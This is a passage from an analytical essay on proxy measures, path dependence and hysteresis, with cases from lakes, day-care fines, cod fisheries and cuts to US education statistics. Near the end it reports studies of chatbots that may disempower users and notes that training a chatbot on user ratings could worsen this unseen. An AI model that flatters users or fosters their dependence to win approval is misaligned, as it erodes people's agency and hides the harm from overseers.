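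A simpler explanation is that reading every paper takes too long. If 300 people apply for a post and each submits five papers, a committee that spends an hour on each paper needs 1,500 hours. Committees might want a shortcut even if no other university used one. In that case, the impact factor persists partly because it saves time, and a coordinated switch would not be enough to get rid of it. It is also unclear whether a different early history would have produced a better measure. The impact factor is good evidence that a widely criticised proxy can survive, but weaker evidence of path dependence in Arthur's sense.

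### Sweden's change of driving side

Arthur illustrated his theory with drivers on an island who can choose either side of the road. Once most of them drive on the left, each driver has an overwhelming reason to do the same, and a small payment to individuals who drive on the right would achieve nothing useful. But a government can switch everyone to the other side at once.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on Sunday 3 September 1967. Its neighbours drove on the right, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking on narrow roads dangerous. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters had nevertheless chosen to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to switch anyway and gave officials four years to prepare. Workers had to change some 360,000 road signs, and bus companies needed vehicles with doors on the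 other side. On the night of the switch, the authorities kept most private traffic off the roads. The remaining drivers stopped shortly before five in the morning, crossed to the right-hand side and waited until five to move on.

The coordinator of such a switch needs authority over nearly all users, an alternative chosen in advance and money for the conversion. Users must also believe that everyone else will change on the set date. All these conditions held in Sweden, where the government could also overrule a public that had voted against the change.

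The new rule also had the advantage of enforcing itself, because by six o'clock it was dangerous to be the only driver on the left. Replacing a proxy is usually harder because people can gain by quietly going back to the old one. Like a school that secretly returns to drilling, a hiring committee that had promised to read every paper could save weeks by looking up impact factors instead.

Research has no equivalent of the Swedish government, either. *The RoRI Atlas of Assessment*, from the Research on Research Institute, describes a growing number of national assessment systems with very different designs and purposes. They may judge individuals or whole universities, and rely on expert reviewers or citation counts. Shawrav argues that even the reformers work largely in parallel and may send researchers inconsistent signals, and proposes light coordination without a new governing body. That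 might help them agree on an alternative, but it would give nobody the authority to set a date for adopting it.

### Software and contracts

Institutions also build a measure into their software. A university may use a score to sort job applications, calculate departmental budgets and produce reports for the government. Companies sell tools for this work. Digital Science's products, for example, include a real-time view of publication performance, and its *From writing the rules to building the tools* (2026) discusses what responsible assessment requires of the people who build the infrastructure.

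The work of changing connected systems can grow faster than the number of systems. If every system exchanges data with every other, 10 systems have 45 connections and 20 have 190, so doubling the systems roughly quadruples the connections engineers have to test. Real systems are rarely this connected, and AI that writes software should reduce the work, but somebody still has to find every place where the old measure affects a decision.

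Changing a contract that uses the old measure requires the agreement of people who may benefit from that measure. Contracts also expire at different times. If an institution has hundreds of five-year contracts and renews a fifth of them each year, it is always bound by some of them. It must pay people to change early or use both measures for years.

LIBOR, an interest rate based on banks' estimates of what it cost them to borrow, shows how long it can take to replace a measure. Lenders used it to set payments on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. In 2012 it became widely known that banks had been submitting false estimates to increase their profits or appear healthier. Regulators favoured rates based on actual transactions, but the main dollar versions of LIBOR lasted until June 2023. Many older contracts did not specify a workable replacement, so in 2022 the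 US Congress passed a law that supplied one.

A public body could avoid some of this expense by agreeing in advance how to replace a measure. Its hospital contracts, for example, could tie payments to the measure of care that an independent office had most recently approved. If a measure failed, the office could replace it and the public body wouldn't have to renegotiate every contract, although hospitals would have a strong reason to lobby the office.

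## When removing the pressure does not restore the earlier state

Even if a public body's contracts let it drop a bad measure whenever it chose, the people it had measured might still behave much as they did under it. Teachers who have drilled pupils for a test for ten years may keep drilling after the test is dropped, because that is now how they teach.

Hysteresis occurs when a system fails to recover after the pressure on it is removed. It differs from path dependence, which can explain why colleges still use an exam that few of them like. With hysteresis, damage remains even after the colleges abandon the exam. If hysteresis is strong enough, a society could meet all four conditions of correction, drop the proxy and still not recover what it lost.

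### A lake with two thresholds

The standard model comes from ecology. In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) describe how a shallow lake changes as people let more nutrients run into it. At first, underwater plants keep the water clear by taking up nutrients, holding down the mud and sheltering *Daphnia*, tiny crustaceans that eat algae. The water stays clear for a long time, then abruptly turns cloudy. Most of the plants disappear, and fish keep the water cloudy by eating the exposed *Daphnia* and stirring up the mud.

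The model is a single equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·x^p/(h^p + x^p)

x is the pollution in the water, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The inflow a adds pollution from outside. The lake removes pollution at the rate bx, so it removes more when it holds more. The last term is recycling, such as nutrients returning to the water from the mud. Recycling is close to zero when x is well below h, and close to its maximum, r, when x is well above h. The exponent p sets how abruptly recycling increases as x passes h.

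If b, r and h are all 1 and p is 8, recycling adds only 0.004 when x is 0.5, but it adds 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.96 when x is 1.5. The pollution stops changing when inflow plus recycling equals removal, which happens at the levels in the table. The balance at the tipping point is unstable, so even a slight change moves the lake toward one of the other two levels.

| Inflow | Clear lake | Tipping point | Cloudy lake |
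|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | none | none | 1.68 |

Suppose the inflow rises slowly from 0.3. Pollution in the clear lake rises gradually to about 0.77 as the inflow reaches 0.66. Past that point, any extra pollution increases recycling more than it increases removal, so pollution climbs to about 1.64, where recycling is nearly at its maximum.

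Cutting the inflow back to 0.65 does not clear the water. While the inflow was rising, the lake had little else to remove, but now it also has to remove almost a full unit of recycled pollution. The inflow has to fall below about 0.39 before inflow and recycling together add less pollution than the lake removes. Pollution then drops from about 1.20 to 0.39.

Between the two thresholds, a shock can move the lake from one state to the other without any change in the inflow. At an inflow of 0.5, a storm that raises pollution from 0.50 to 0.95 does no lasting harm, but one that raises it to 1.05 leaves the lake cloudy. A brief clean-up that brings a cloudy lake below 1.00 will clear it. At an inflow of 0.6, the clear lake looks much the same, but a shock of 0.28 is enough to tip it, compared with 0.50 before. Scheffer and colleagues give the example of Lake Apopka in Florida, where a hurricane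 in 1947 destroyed the plants and probably triggered the collapse in water quality. Changes in the surrounding farmland had already made the lake vulnerable.

Recycling does not always produce two thresholds. If p is 2, recycling increases so gradually that the lake has only one resting level for each inflow, and the lake clears along the same path it followed as it clouded. If p is 8 but the lake removes pollution more slowly, with b at 0.6, the lower threshold is −0.11. Inflow cannot be negative, so this lake would stay cloudy even if nothing flowed in.

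That last case is important for proxies because abolishing a proxy cuts its pressure to zero. A gap between the two thresholds is therefore not enough to make the damage permanent after full abolition. The habits that the proxy created would also have to sustain themselves without any pressure. Ordinary hysteresis is more likely to prevent recovery after a partial reform, which leaves some pressure in place. For example, when Congress replaced No Child Left Behind, it kept the yearly tests and some of the penalties. The remaining pressure might sustain habits that it would have been too weak to create.

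### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known evidence about people, from a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They cancelled the fine at the start of week 17.

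| Late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered several explanations, which differ in what they imply about recovery.

Before the fine, parents might have feared that the centre would expel their child if they were late too often, because their contract did not specify the consequences. Perhaps they inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and still believed this after the centre cancelled it. If so, a manager could probably restore punctuality with a credible threat of a harsher penalty.

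The fine may instead have changed a social norm, so that parents who had thought of the teacher's waiting as a kindness began to see it as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini summarise the result as "once a commodity, always a commodity", though they concede that they needed three separate norms to explain three facts.

Their other suggestion most resembles the lake example. A single late parent keeps a teacher from going home, but if several parents are already late, one more makes almost no difference to her. Parents therefore have less reason to hurry when others are late, so both general punctuality and general lateness can sustain themselves.

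The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks that Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini ran a follow-up that adopted some of his suggestions, and the managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), lateness again rose under a 10-shekel fine at six centres, then rose further in the three weeks after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. The follow-up supports the original finding, but it comes from the same researchers.

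Other evidence points the opposite way. In online surveys, people who imagined a similar situation said a fine would make them more punctual, and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. In the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining parents in January 2013, late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, think the fine worked because the town consulted parents first and stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine also rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The drop suggests that putting a price on an obligation need not destroy it, but there was no comparison group, and the figures do not show what would happen if the town dropped the fine.

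### The northern cod

The northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador has had much longer to recover. Boats caught about 800,000 tonnes there in 1968. In the 1980s Canadian officials estimated how many fish were left partly from how much commercial trawlers caught per hour. This was a poor proxy because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals that trawlers could still find, which kept catch rates up while the stock shrank. Inshore fishermen, who waited for the cod to come to them, complained that there were fewer.

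In July 1992 the government closed the fishery for what it expected to be two years, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. It allowed a small inshore fishery in the late 1990s but closed it in 2003. The stock grew for about a decade from the mid-2000s before stalling. The government ended the moratorium in June 2024 with a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch. The reopening partly reflected scientists' recent decision to lower their estimate of how large the stock had to be to leave the danger zone.

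The cod may have a second stable state. Large cod eat smaller fish that feed on cod eggs and larvae, so when the large cod disappeared, those fish may have helped to keep the stock low. But there are simpler explanations. The cod's main prey, a small fish called capelin, also became scarce, and people never stopped fishing for cod entirely. Recovery from such a low point takes decades anyway, since a stock that falls to 1% of its former size and then grows by 15% a year needs 33 years to return.

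Newfoundland and Labrador lost about a tenth of its population between 1991 and 2001, and much of its fishing industry turned to crab and shrimp. Even if the cod recovered fully, the crews and processing plants of 1968 would not come back.

### Slow recovery or a second stable state

A new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80% in 1973. According to the Resilience Alliance, the lake still had oxygen-starved water in 1981, because phosphorus was coming out of the sediment. Eight years can be too short to tell whether a lake is recovering slowly as the phosphorus in its sediment runs down, or has settled into a second stable state in which it keeps replenishing that phosphorus.

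The day-care study followed the centres for only four weeks after the fine was removed. Lateness at the fined centres had risen by 10.7 pickups a week. If the old norm were returning at a rate that would undo half of this increase in six months, lateness would have fallen by only about one pickup a week by the end of the study. That drop would have been too small to detect, because the average for the six centres varied between 16.2 and 20.5 from week to week. People may regain a norm much more slowly than they lose it. Gneezy and Rustichini thought four weeks should have been enough, but they based this on how quickly parents had changed their behaviour under the fine, which took only two or three weeks.

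If recovery is just slow, people can wait or try to speed it up. If there is a second stable state, waiting will not help, but a short, strong push might restore the earlier state permanently. Walker and Meyers (2004) built a database of ecological thresholds largely because these two situations can call for very different management.

However, a lake can recover so slowly that the damage is effectively irreversible for everyone alive today, even if the lake has no second stable state. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* describes lakes whose surrounding soils hold so much phosphorus that they could keep polluting the water for centuries unless people manage the soil differently.

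A sudden jump in the data is weak evidence of a second stable state. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, point out that the conditions may have jumped too, or that the system may change sharply at a threshold and recover at that same threshold. They conclude that field data can never settle the question without experiments and models.

One test for a second stable state is to hold conditions steady between the two suspected thresholds for longer than the slowest part of the system takes to respond. A cloudy lake will clear in that time if its recovery is only delayed, but not if it is in a second stable state. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its underwater plants around 1970 and regained them only in the 1990s, at a much lower phosphorus level. Scheffer and colleagues present this as hysteresis. But plants and fish in other shallow lakes have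 taken 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients, so delay could account for part of the difference in phosphorus levels.

Averaging data over several years can also help test whether a system has two stable states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. If lakes with similar nutrient levels have two stable states, averaging several years of data should remove the noise and leave two distinct groups. This happened in simulated lakes with two states, but the groups never appeared in the real lakes, where nutrients predicted the amount of algae better as the averages grew longer. Among the 99 lakes with enough data, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in five-year averages.

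Researchers can also try a temporary intervention. Scheffer and colleagues cite experiments in which removing most of the fish cleared a lake permanently, provided that nutrient levels were not too high. Davidson and colleagues reply that where nutrients had not also fallen, later monitoring typically found the water clouding again over five to ten years. In those lakes, removing the fish had cleared the water only temporarily, without moving the lake to a new stable state.

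Shallow lakes are supposed to be the clearest case of a second stable state, so these results make it risky to assume that institutions have one. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* similarly found that many accepted shifts in nine long-studied lakes did not fit the theory. The question is still open, though, because Davidson and colleagues measured algae, whereas the evidence from Lake Veluwe concerns plants. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, also still treats shallow lakes as the standard example in discussing slowing recovery as a warning of collapse.

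### Norms and trust after a target has gone

Unlike a lake, people can remember the earlier state, plan a return to it and pay for the transition. But foresight can delay recovery. English hospital managers have seen waiting-time targets and public rankings come back after ministers dropped them, so managers who expect new ones have good reason to keep the habits they formed under the old ones. Learning does not guarantee stability. In Carpenter, Brock and Hanson's *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (1999), simulated people updated their beliefs as they polluted a lake, and in many runs the lake kept swinging between its states.

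For professional norms, the most useful test may be what newcomers do. Scheffer and Carpenter discuss sea creatures that settle on a surface all at once and keep other species out until they die of old age. They would not call such a community a second stable state unless it could renew itself over several generations. Suppose a ministry abolishes its reading test at a time when every teacher drills pupils. None of these teachers ever changes, and 8% of teachers leave each year. The share who drill falls to 43% after ten years and 8% after thirty if the replacements do not drill, but it stays at 100% if they copy what most of their colleagues do.

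In the second case, the ministry could try to push a few schools toward teaching whole books by placing enough new teachers in each to form a majority. If those schools were still teaching whole books years after the ministry stopped choosing their staff, while similar schools were still drilling, that would be good evidence of two stable states.

Distrust can also sustain itself. Suppose a hospital used to punish nurses for reporting falsified waiting times. It has since dropped its waiting-time target and replaced the managers, but the nurses still expect punishment, so they report nothing and never learn that the new managers would listen. The hospital could have an outside body receive all reports for two years and publish what the managers did about each one. If nurses kept reporting after those two years, the scheme would have worked. If they stopped, either the managers were still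 punishing them or two years was too short. If reporting also rose at similar hospitals without the scheme, trust was probably returning on its own.

Evidence of this kind is hard to collect because a government that drops a target usually drops it everywhere on the same day, leaving no regions still under the target for comparison, and may also stop collecting the data. A ministry that wanted this evidence could drop the target in different regions in different years and keep measuring the old behaviour for at least as long as it takes most of the staff to turn over.

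## Signs that a society is losing the ability to correct course

Without replacing its reading test, a ministry can learn a lot about whether it still could. It can find out who measures reading outside the schools, how well teachers mark essays without software, whether parents' complaints have ever changed the rules, and what the last new test cost. These questions correspond to the four conditions of correction, and governments, hospitals and researchers already collect some of the answers.

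| Condition | Sign | Existing data | Worrying reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Years from first warning to official admission | Inquiries, court records | Delays grow longer | Nobody can count failures that are still hidden |
| Recognition | Audit measures outside the control of the people judged | Agencies' budgets and publication schedules | A measure ends without a replacement | A measure can survive but get worse |
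| Alternative | Performance without AI | Hospital records, experiments | Unaided results fall while aided results rise | People may no longer need the skill |
| Alternative | Training places | Enrolment figures | Places fall faster than the need for people to check the work | Graduates may depend on AI themselves |
| Alternative | Rehearsals without the automated system | Drills, outages | Staff cannot keep essential services running | Staff may prepare specially for a drill |
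| Leverage | Labour's share of income and tax | National accounts | Both shares fall | People can also have power through votes or ownership |
| Leverage | How often protests or court cases change a system | Court records, databases of campaigns | People win their cases but the rules stay the same | A government may give way before anyone protests |
| Transition | Cost and success of actual reversals | Project accounts | Each reversal costs more, or the old measure returns | People may attempt only the easy ones |

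Averaging these signs would be a mistake, because correction needs all four conditions at once. A country that scored 9 out of 10 on three conditions and zero on leverage would average 6.75 and still be unable to correct anything. The signs must also concern the same institution, since a good supply of doctors does not help anyone replace a school test.

The delay between the first warning and an official admission was about fourteen years at Wells Fargo and five at both Stafford Hospital and Robodebt. This delay is particularly easy to misread, because recent failures will always seem to have come out quickly while the slow ones are still hidden. Suppose half of all failures take 3 years to come out and half take 15, for an average of 9. Someone who studies failures in 2026 that had a first warning in 2020 will find only the quick ones and calculate an average of 3.

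### The cuts to American education statistics

The United States came close to losing much of its best audit measure of schools in 2025. On February 10, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, cancelled contracts for much of the work of the Education Department's research institute (Binkley and Toness, 2025). The institute includes the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, the test that exposed inflated state scores under No Child Left Behind.

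The department valued the contracts at $881 million. Martin and Guaglianone (2025), in *‘At what point does it break?’*, put the value closer to $820 million and the savings well below that, because the government had already spent part of the money. The Washington Times (2025) repeated some of the government's examples of waste, including $1.5 million to observe clerical work at a mail centre and $3 million for a report showing that schools had not used earlier reports.

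A spokeswoman said the cuts would not affect NAEP, but that month the department cancelled its test of 17-year-olds. In March it dismissed all but 3 of the statistics center's 102 employees, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). The remaining staff were in charge of a $307 million budget.

The department replied that contractors did all of NAEP's research and still had their contracts. It also said the institute had spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year without effectively identifying what improves teaching. Former employees told K-12 Dive that their job had been to check the contractors' work, and that they lost access to their files before they could pass on what they knew. The center did rely heavily on contractors, who received 93% of its budget even before the cuts. But that reliance makes the few people who can judge the contractors'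 work more important.

The education secretary, Linda McMahon, wanted to keep NAEP. Without it, she said, states could be "a little manipulative with their own results", which is why an audit measure is needed. But KQED's *The Nation's Report Card Gets Smaller with Cuts to Assessments* reports that DOGE was demanding a 50% cut to the programme, which cost about $190 million a year. In April 2025 NAEP's governing board voted to drop more than a dozen tests planned through 2032, including all the writing tests. Martin West, its vice chair, said the board was trying to save the 2026 reading and maths tests, which Congress requires.

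Those tests went ahead, and the board expects the results in early 2027. In May 2026 it voted 16–3 for a new schedule that restores some of the lost tests and offers states more results of their own. The administration had asked for $137 million for NAEP for the next year, compared with the $193 million Congress had been providing, according to The 74's *A year ago, experts worried about NAEP's future* (2026).

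The center's other work has recovered much less. By July 2026 it had 12 employees. Its annual report on American education had new data that year for only 17 of 702 indicators (Sparks, 2026, *Education Data Collection Has Cratered Under Trump. Can It Be Rebuilt?*). The Pell Institute's *NCES One Year Later*, by a former employee of the center, lists 14 studies and other products that are still cancelled. The department told Chalkbeat that it would award a new contract for its main collection of school statistics by the end of September 2026. It also commissioned a review of the institute but, FutureEd reported, had not committed to any of the recommendations.

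Martinez and Provasnik (2026), in *A Vision and Strategy for Remaking the National Center for Education Statistics*, expect the lost expertise to take years to recover. They also found broad agreement that the government should not simply restore the center as it was in 2024, when it was already slow and short of staff.

The partial recovery of NAEP supports the view that losses from such a drift can be recovered. Congress had written the main tests into law, and politicians of both parties used the results, so NAEP had defenders when it was threatened. But nobody can now test the 17-year-olds of 2025. Students of that age last took the long-term version of NAEP in 2012 and will not take it again before 2033, a gap of at least 21 years.

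Children who take the long-term test also answer questions about their reading habits. In 1984, 35% of 13-year-olds said they read for fun every day, but in 2025 only 14% did (Carrillo, 2026, *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math*). These answers are some of the best national evidence of a loss that test scores could miss. The next ones are also due in 2033.

A test that continues but gets worse may do more harm than one that visibly stops. By August 2025 the center had laid off all but one of its psychometricians, the specialists who make sure questions are fair and accurate. The governing board lent it five people with technical experience, and the department said everyone was working to maintain NAEP's "gold-standard status". If errors do occur, the results could still come out on time and look normal.

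### Federal statistics as a whole

The American Statistical Association found that most of the 13 main federal statistical agencies lost 20–30% of their staff in 2025. On August 1 of that year, President Trump fired the Commissioner of Labor Statistics over accusations that the association calls unfounded. The firing is a worrying sign even if every later employment figure is accurate, because people judge governments by those figures, and a statistician who can lose her job over them is no longer fully independent of the government.

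When asked about trust and politicisation, the US chief statistician, Mark Calabria, said that everything in government "is embedded in politics and is embedded in accountability" (Nextgov, *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its 'basic mission'*, 2025). He has a point, since an agency that answers to nobody could also produce bad statistics for years. But an agency can answer to Congress or outside reviewers for its methods without answering to the president for its results.

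The situation has since become more stable. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven agencies were hiring again and that most still published their regular statistics; the education center was the exception. Only 6 of the 13 agencies had a permanent head.

Surveys of public trust are harder to interpret. The association reported that the share of adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% that September. A later estimate from the same project was 51%, which did not differ significantly from its figure for June 2025. And if the statistics are getting less reliable, a fall in trust would mean people are noticing.

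### Whether people could take over again

Hospitals that record how many growths doctors find without AI already have a good sign of whether doctors can still do the work without it. Other services could run a similar test. A benefits office, for example, could turn off its automated system for one day a year and count how many claims its staff decide correctly. It should count separately for staff who joined after the system arrived, because a good overall result may depend on a few experienced people who are about to retire.

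Accidents are a more reliable test than planned exercises, because nobody can prepare specially for them. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Some hospitals went back to paper records. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered much sooner. Companies with similar technology can evidently differ greatly in how well they cope without it.

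Managers may reasonably refuse to turn off a system if people could die, but their refusal shows that they do not believe they have a usable alternative. They could start by testing a shutdown in a simulator or a single ward.

The number of people who can still judge the work is more important to track than the number of training places, and may be far smaller than the number who used to do the work. Training places are easier to count, but a fall can simply mean that society needs fewer people in that job. An institution can also bring training back, as the US Naval Academy did in 2015 when it resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

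### Leverage and the cost of reversals

The International Labour Organization estimated that workers received 52.4% of the world's income in 2024, 1.6 percentage points less than in 2004. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, though some of the income tax falls on investments. If labour's shares of income and tax revenue both fell sharply, citizens would have less to withhold from a government that ignored them. A slow fall would be a weaker sign, since labour's share of income began to decline long before AI could do much work.

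Protest has also become less effective, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Erica Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did after 2010. These campaigns sought far more than a new way of measuring something, so a better sign for proxies is how many people win individual cases before the rules change, as hundreds did before Robodebt ended.

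Records of past reversals could help estimate how quickly correction is getting harder. Suppose replacing a school test cost $100 million in 2016, and a similar replacement costs $200 million in 2026 after adjusting for inflation. The cost has grown by about 7% a year. A ministry could compare that rate with its budget growth to estimate how long it will be able to afford a change. Two reversals are seldom similar enough to give a precise answer. The ministry should also check after five years whether the old measure has come back.

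### More code than software

A gap between activity and results can be an early sign of drift. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but raised software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match either. If companies reward programmers for the amount of code they produce, some of the extra code may raise that measure without being useful to anyone.

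But the same gap could appear without any drift. Suppose writing code is 35% of the work behind a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing are the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the total work falls to 0.65 + 0.35/2.8 = 0.775 of what it was. The same staff can then produce about 29% more releases, almost exactly the increase in the study, without wasting any effort.

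Programmers may also be writing tools for their own use or making each release better. To distinguish drift from these explanations, researchers could compare companies that reward coding activity with similar companies that do not. If the gap is much wider at the companies that reward it, drift is probably part of the cause.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Some scientists hope to detect an approaching threshold without knowing what causes it. They look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small shocks as it nears a threshold. Recovery slows because the forces that push the system away from its usual state almost cancel out the forces that restore it.

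In the earlier lake model, the clear lake tips when the inflow reaches about 0.66. If one unit of time is a year, the lake removes half of a small extra dose of pollution in about 8 months at an inflow of 0.3, 9 months at 0.5 and 11 months at 0.6. At 0.65 it takes 24 months. Slower recovery therefore provides little warning until the inflow is close to the threshold.

Researchers usually cannot shock a system and time its recovery, so they study its ordinary fluctuations. When recovery is slow, each reading tends to resemble the one before. In the same model, the correlation between pollution levels in consecutive years rises from about 0.37 at an inflow of 0.3 to 0.71 at an inflow of 0.65. But with only twenty yearly readings, chance typically shifts the estimated correlation by 0.15 to 0.2. Many social statistics come out once a year, so it could take decades to confirm a warning.

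The method has worked in some experiments. Carpenter and colleagues gradually added large predatory fish to a lake and detected warning signs more than a year before its food web finished changing (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). Pace and colleagues fertilised a lake until the signs appeared, then stopped, and the algae soon declined (*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*, 2017).

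Slowing has been a less reliable warning sign outside experiments. In the study of nine lakes mentioned earlier, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, most indicators predicted abrupt changes no better than chance. A large, sudden shock can also tip a system that showed no slowing. False alarms are common too, partly because of how researchers choose their examples. Boettiger and Hastings, in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), simulated systems that were not approaching a threshold and picked out the runs that had collapsed by chance. These runs often showed the supposed warning signs.

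Slowing recovery is an even less reliable warning sign in institutions than in lakes, because nobody has shown that institutions have similar thresholds. A hospital that takes longer each year to clear its winter backlog still has a problem worth investigating, whether or not it is near a threshold, but the cause may simply be a smaller budget.

### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues proposed more direct measures in 2025, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether people can understand new laws without AI's help. Most would be hard to collect. If an executive approves 50 AI recommendations a day, for example, it is unclear who made the decisions. One could record how often the executive rejects a recommendation, but a low rate might mean either that the advice is good or that the executive isn't reading it.

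*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) scored AI assistants on six kinds of behaviour, such as encouraging people to learn and leaving important decisions to them. It found low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. These scores may help people choose an assistant, but they do not measure whether people have lost any abilities or power.

*Who's in Charge?* searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might disempower the user. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but these were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. The potential for disempowerment also rose over time. The study could not follow people afterwards, so it mainly measured the risk of harm rather than actual harm.

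Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that trained its chatbot to earn high ratings could therefore make the problem worse while its customers reported that the product was improving. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because only the company has the conversations.

None of these studies measures whether a loss of influence is permanent. A person who lets a chatbot write every difficult message can stop at any time. To learn whether people can recover, researchers would have to follow some who stopped using AI, as Pedersen and colleagues did with endoscopists.

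### When a sign becomes a target

Officials could game all of these signs if their careers depended on them. A minister who had to show that a service could run without AI might schedule the rehearsal for a quiet Sunday. A minister who had to shorten the time between warning and admission might discourage staff from writing warnings down. Counting audit measures would encourage a government to set up many trivial ones.

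Keeping a measure free of consequences creates a different danger, because a measure that nobody uses is easy to cut. NAEP survived partly because politicians use it. Mark White, a Tennessee legislator who chairs its governing board, told The 74 that his state realised its standards were too low when it compared its results with NAEP in 2011. But public attention gives politicians a reason to care how the scores look. When Florida's reading scores fell in 2024, its education commissioner blamed the choice of schools in the sample. The new state-level results will make NAEP more useful and may give states more reason to try to influence it.

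One compromise is to let a bad reading trigger an investigation but no automatic penalty, as happened with the mortality figures at Stafford. Hospitals would still have some reason to improve their figures artificially, so inspectors should also visit some at random. Suppose that 10% of a country's hospitals falsify their figures and inspectors visit 20 at random each year. The chance that every hospital they visit is honest is about 0.9^20, or 12%, in one year and 1.5% over two. Random visits would probably reveal the gaming fairly soon, provided the inspectors can recognise bad care without the figures and neither the hospitals nor the minister can stop them from publishing their findings.
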